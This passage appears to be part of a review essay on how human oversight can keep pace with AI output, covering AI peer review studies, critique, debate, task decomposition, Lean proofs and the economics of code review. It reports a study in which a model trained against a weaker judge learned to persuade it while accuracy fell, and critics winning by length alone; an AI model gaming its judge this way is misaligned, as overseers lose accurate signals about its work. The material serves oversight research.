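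Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work. The automated accounts mostly followed fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version appeared, and coding agents accounted for less than 2% of pull requests. The slower handling of automated changes is therefore weak evidence about coding agents. A firm also has more control than an open project over how much its staff submit. If it limits how many items wait for review, it has a better chance of keeping the time that AI review saves.

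*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at the AAAI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar each. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues.

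Among the reviewers and organisers who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The AI reviews didn't replace any human reviewers, so everyone involved had one more review to read.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had. But two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers,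 so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. Newer models may score higher but won't necessarily overlap less.

The scientists spent 469 hours on these judgements, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. AI reviews in the study contained about four criticisms each, so a review that costs less than a dollar to produce could take someone 40 minutes to judge properly. A reviewer who has just read the paper would probably be quicker. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) concludes that the bottleneck moves from producing criticism to deciding which criticisms are justified.

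### Critique, debate and smaller questions

Researchers have worked for several years on AI critique, in which a model points out what is wrong with a piece of work and a person decides whether the criticism is right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested an early version, OpenAI's CriticGPT, on code into which contractors had inserted bugs. The contractors rated critiques partly on whether they mentioned the inserted bug and whether they reported bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working with CriticGPT were no more accurate than CriticGPT alone.

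In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge, who may know less than either, picks one. The hope is that a false argument will lose because the opponent can point to its weakest step, which is easier to check than the whole argument.

In theory, this could make human checking grow far more slowly than the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple logical steps. One system writes down the result of every step. The other either accepts them all or names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge has to read is at most

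log₂(number of steps) + 3.

For a million steps, this is 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. For ten million steps, it is 27 bits. With the same tenfold increase, the AI screen in the earlier example would have needed ten times as much human checking.

The proof assumes that the opponent finds every mistake and that the judge can tell for certain whether a step is right. Real arguments rarely meet these conditions. Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people in five experiments about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the correct statement out of two, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change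 that could easily be due to chance.

Debate therefore helped, but the judges scored only 7.6 percentage points above chance. Weighted voting by several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, though it also multiplies the human time needed. In a study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

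An organisation might want to save the judge's time by using a cheaper AI system as the judge. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they tested this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for approving individual documents. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The model learned to persuade the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words.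 Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because length alone swayed the judge, as it may also sway busy human readers.

Another approach, developed by Christiano et al. and Leike et al. in 2018, is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. A reviewer of the supplier plan could check separately whether the savings add up, whether the prices match the quotes and how much it would cost to cancel the current contract. An AI system could do most of these checks and show the evidence. The approach helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and it would be harder to break down the question of whether the current supplier is the only one that will deliver at short notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research has the same problem, because some of the smaller questions still need judgement and experts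 may disagree about them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines these ideas by having AI advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a much weaker judge can check. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank such methods for everyday work. Checking each step has worked well in mathematics, where a step is either right or wrong, but most office work has no such steps.

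### Let a proof checker do the reading

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. People or AI systems can write these proofs in Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013. A small program at Lean's core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, and the AI has to try again.

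Formal proof lets people rely on arguments they haven't fully followed. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and found that it needed only minor corrections.

The difference matters more when AI writes many proofs. Suppose an AI system writes 700 mathematics manuscripts, and 300 of them come with proof code that a computer can check. If a mathematician needs 20 hours to check a manuscript by hand, the other 400 will take 8,000 hours. For the 300 with code, the mathematician mainly has to confirm that the code proves what the manuscript claims.

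The same method works for some software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI system that rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and then proved the new version correct for every possible input. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of expert work. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A person still has to check that the proof addresses the intended claim. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees the statement written in Lean, but that somebody has to read this statement to see whether it matches the conjecture in the title. If it doesn't, Lean will accept a correct proof of something else without an error message. Reviewers also have to look for shortcuts, such as a marker that lets Lean accept an unfinished step.

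Suppose a firm asks for a program that sorts a list of invoices by date and for a proof that its output is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice satisfies this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The firm also needs a proof that the output contains the same invoices as the input. People can easily forget this second requirement, and the proof checker won't detect that it is missing.

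Proofs can also cover less than they seem to. For example, a proof that programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error may apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, and only to inputs up to a set size. It also doesn't show that the library gives correct answers.

Even so, the human work grows slowly. The length of a statement doesn't depend on the length of its proof, so a proof of 100,000 lines takes people no more time than one of 100. If a firm wants the same guarantee for a thousand programs, for example that none can read another customer's data, experts may be able to write most of the requirement once.

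Few office documents can benefit directly from formal proof. Nobody can write "this contract protects the client" in a form that Lean could check. But ordinary software can confirm that a table adds up or that the prices in a plan match the suppliers' price lists. Reviewers then don't have to check these things themselves in every document.

### Whether people should still review everything

Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from the shortage of human reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to verify AI output will limit how much useful work AI can do. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. Firms then find it profitable to use work that nobody has checked.

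For example, suppose a correct piece of work is worth $100 to a firm. One piece in ten is faulty. It is worth nothing and does $300 of damage, of which the firm bears $100 and its customers $200. A check costs $25 and finds every fault. With checks, the firm earns an average of $90 − $25 = $65 per item. Without them, it earns $90 − $10 = $80, so it doesn't check. But if we include the customers' losses, unchecked work is worth only $90 − $30 = $60 per item, less than the $65 with checks. The firm would check if it had to pay for all the damage, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability.

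They also warn that the supply of reviewers could shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms now give much of that routine work to AI. They argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because both systems have the same blind spots. The evidence on shared errors partly supports this argument.

The assumption that human verification can't be done with much less effort is harder to defend. A mathematician who reads a one-page statement instead of a forty-page proof has far less to check. Firms also haven't responded to the shortage quite as the model predicts. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied increased their review labour by 43% after adopting agents, though these firms may be more careful than most.

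Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents should take over most code review. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and earlier research found that review comments were more often about style and small improvements than about deep errors. Monperrus expects mandatory human review of AI-written code to become a formality as volumes grow. The paper proposes that a separate agent check routine changes, while people review high-risk changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

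*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's automatic review system has examined more than 535,000 code changes and released more than 331,000. The released changes caused problems in live products one-fiftieth as often as changes that people had reviewed. The comparison favors the system because the system sorts changes by risk, and people presumably review the harder ones. Still, the results suggest that a company can find many changes that are safe to release without a human reviewer.

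Monperrus is least convincing on how much agents already catch. The argument relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents solve more than 80% of tasks. But the wrong changes in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had all passed the tests of a version of that benchmark, and stronger tests reject 18.6% of the solutions that pass that version's tests. Monperrus acknowledges that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share blind spots, and proposes requiring several agents to agree, which helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Another proposal is that agents should say when they are unsure, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests an AI judge that does this, warns that no automated judge should be the only one for important decisions, because it can be confident and wrong.

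Suppose the department with 200 items a week adds an AI reviewer that misses 45% of errors and flags 9% of sound items, and people check everything it flags. Without the AI reviewer, an hour of human review saved 2.8 hours of rework on the most costly items and 1.4 hours on the moderately costly ones. If people also read the items the AI reviewer passes and still catch 70% of the remaining errors, each hour of this extra reading saves about 1.5 hours of rework on the most costly items but only 0.7 on the moderately costly ones. The department should keep reading all of the most costly items, but read the moderately costly ones only when the AI reviewer flags them.

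If the errors the AI reviewer misses are also harder for people to spot, human review saves even less than this. But the calculation counts only the department's own rework. A benefits office that used it would leave out the harm to people whose claims it wrongly rejected, and could conclude that nobody needs to read claims whose errors the office can easily correct.
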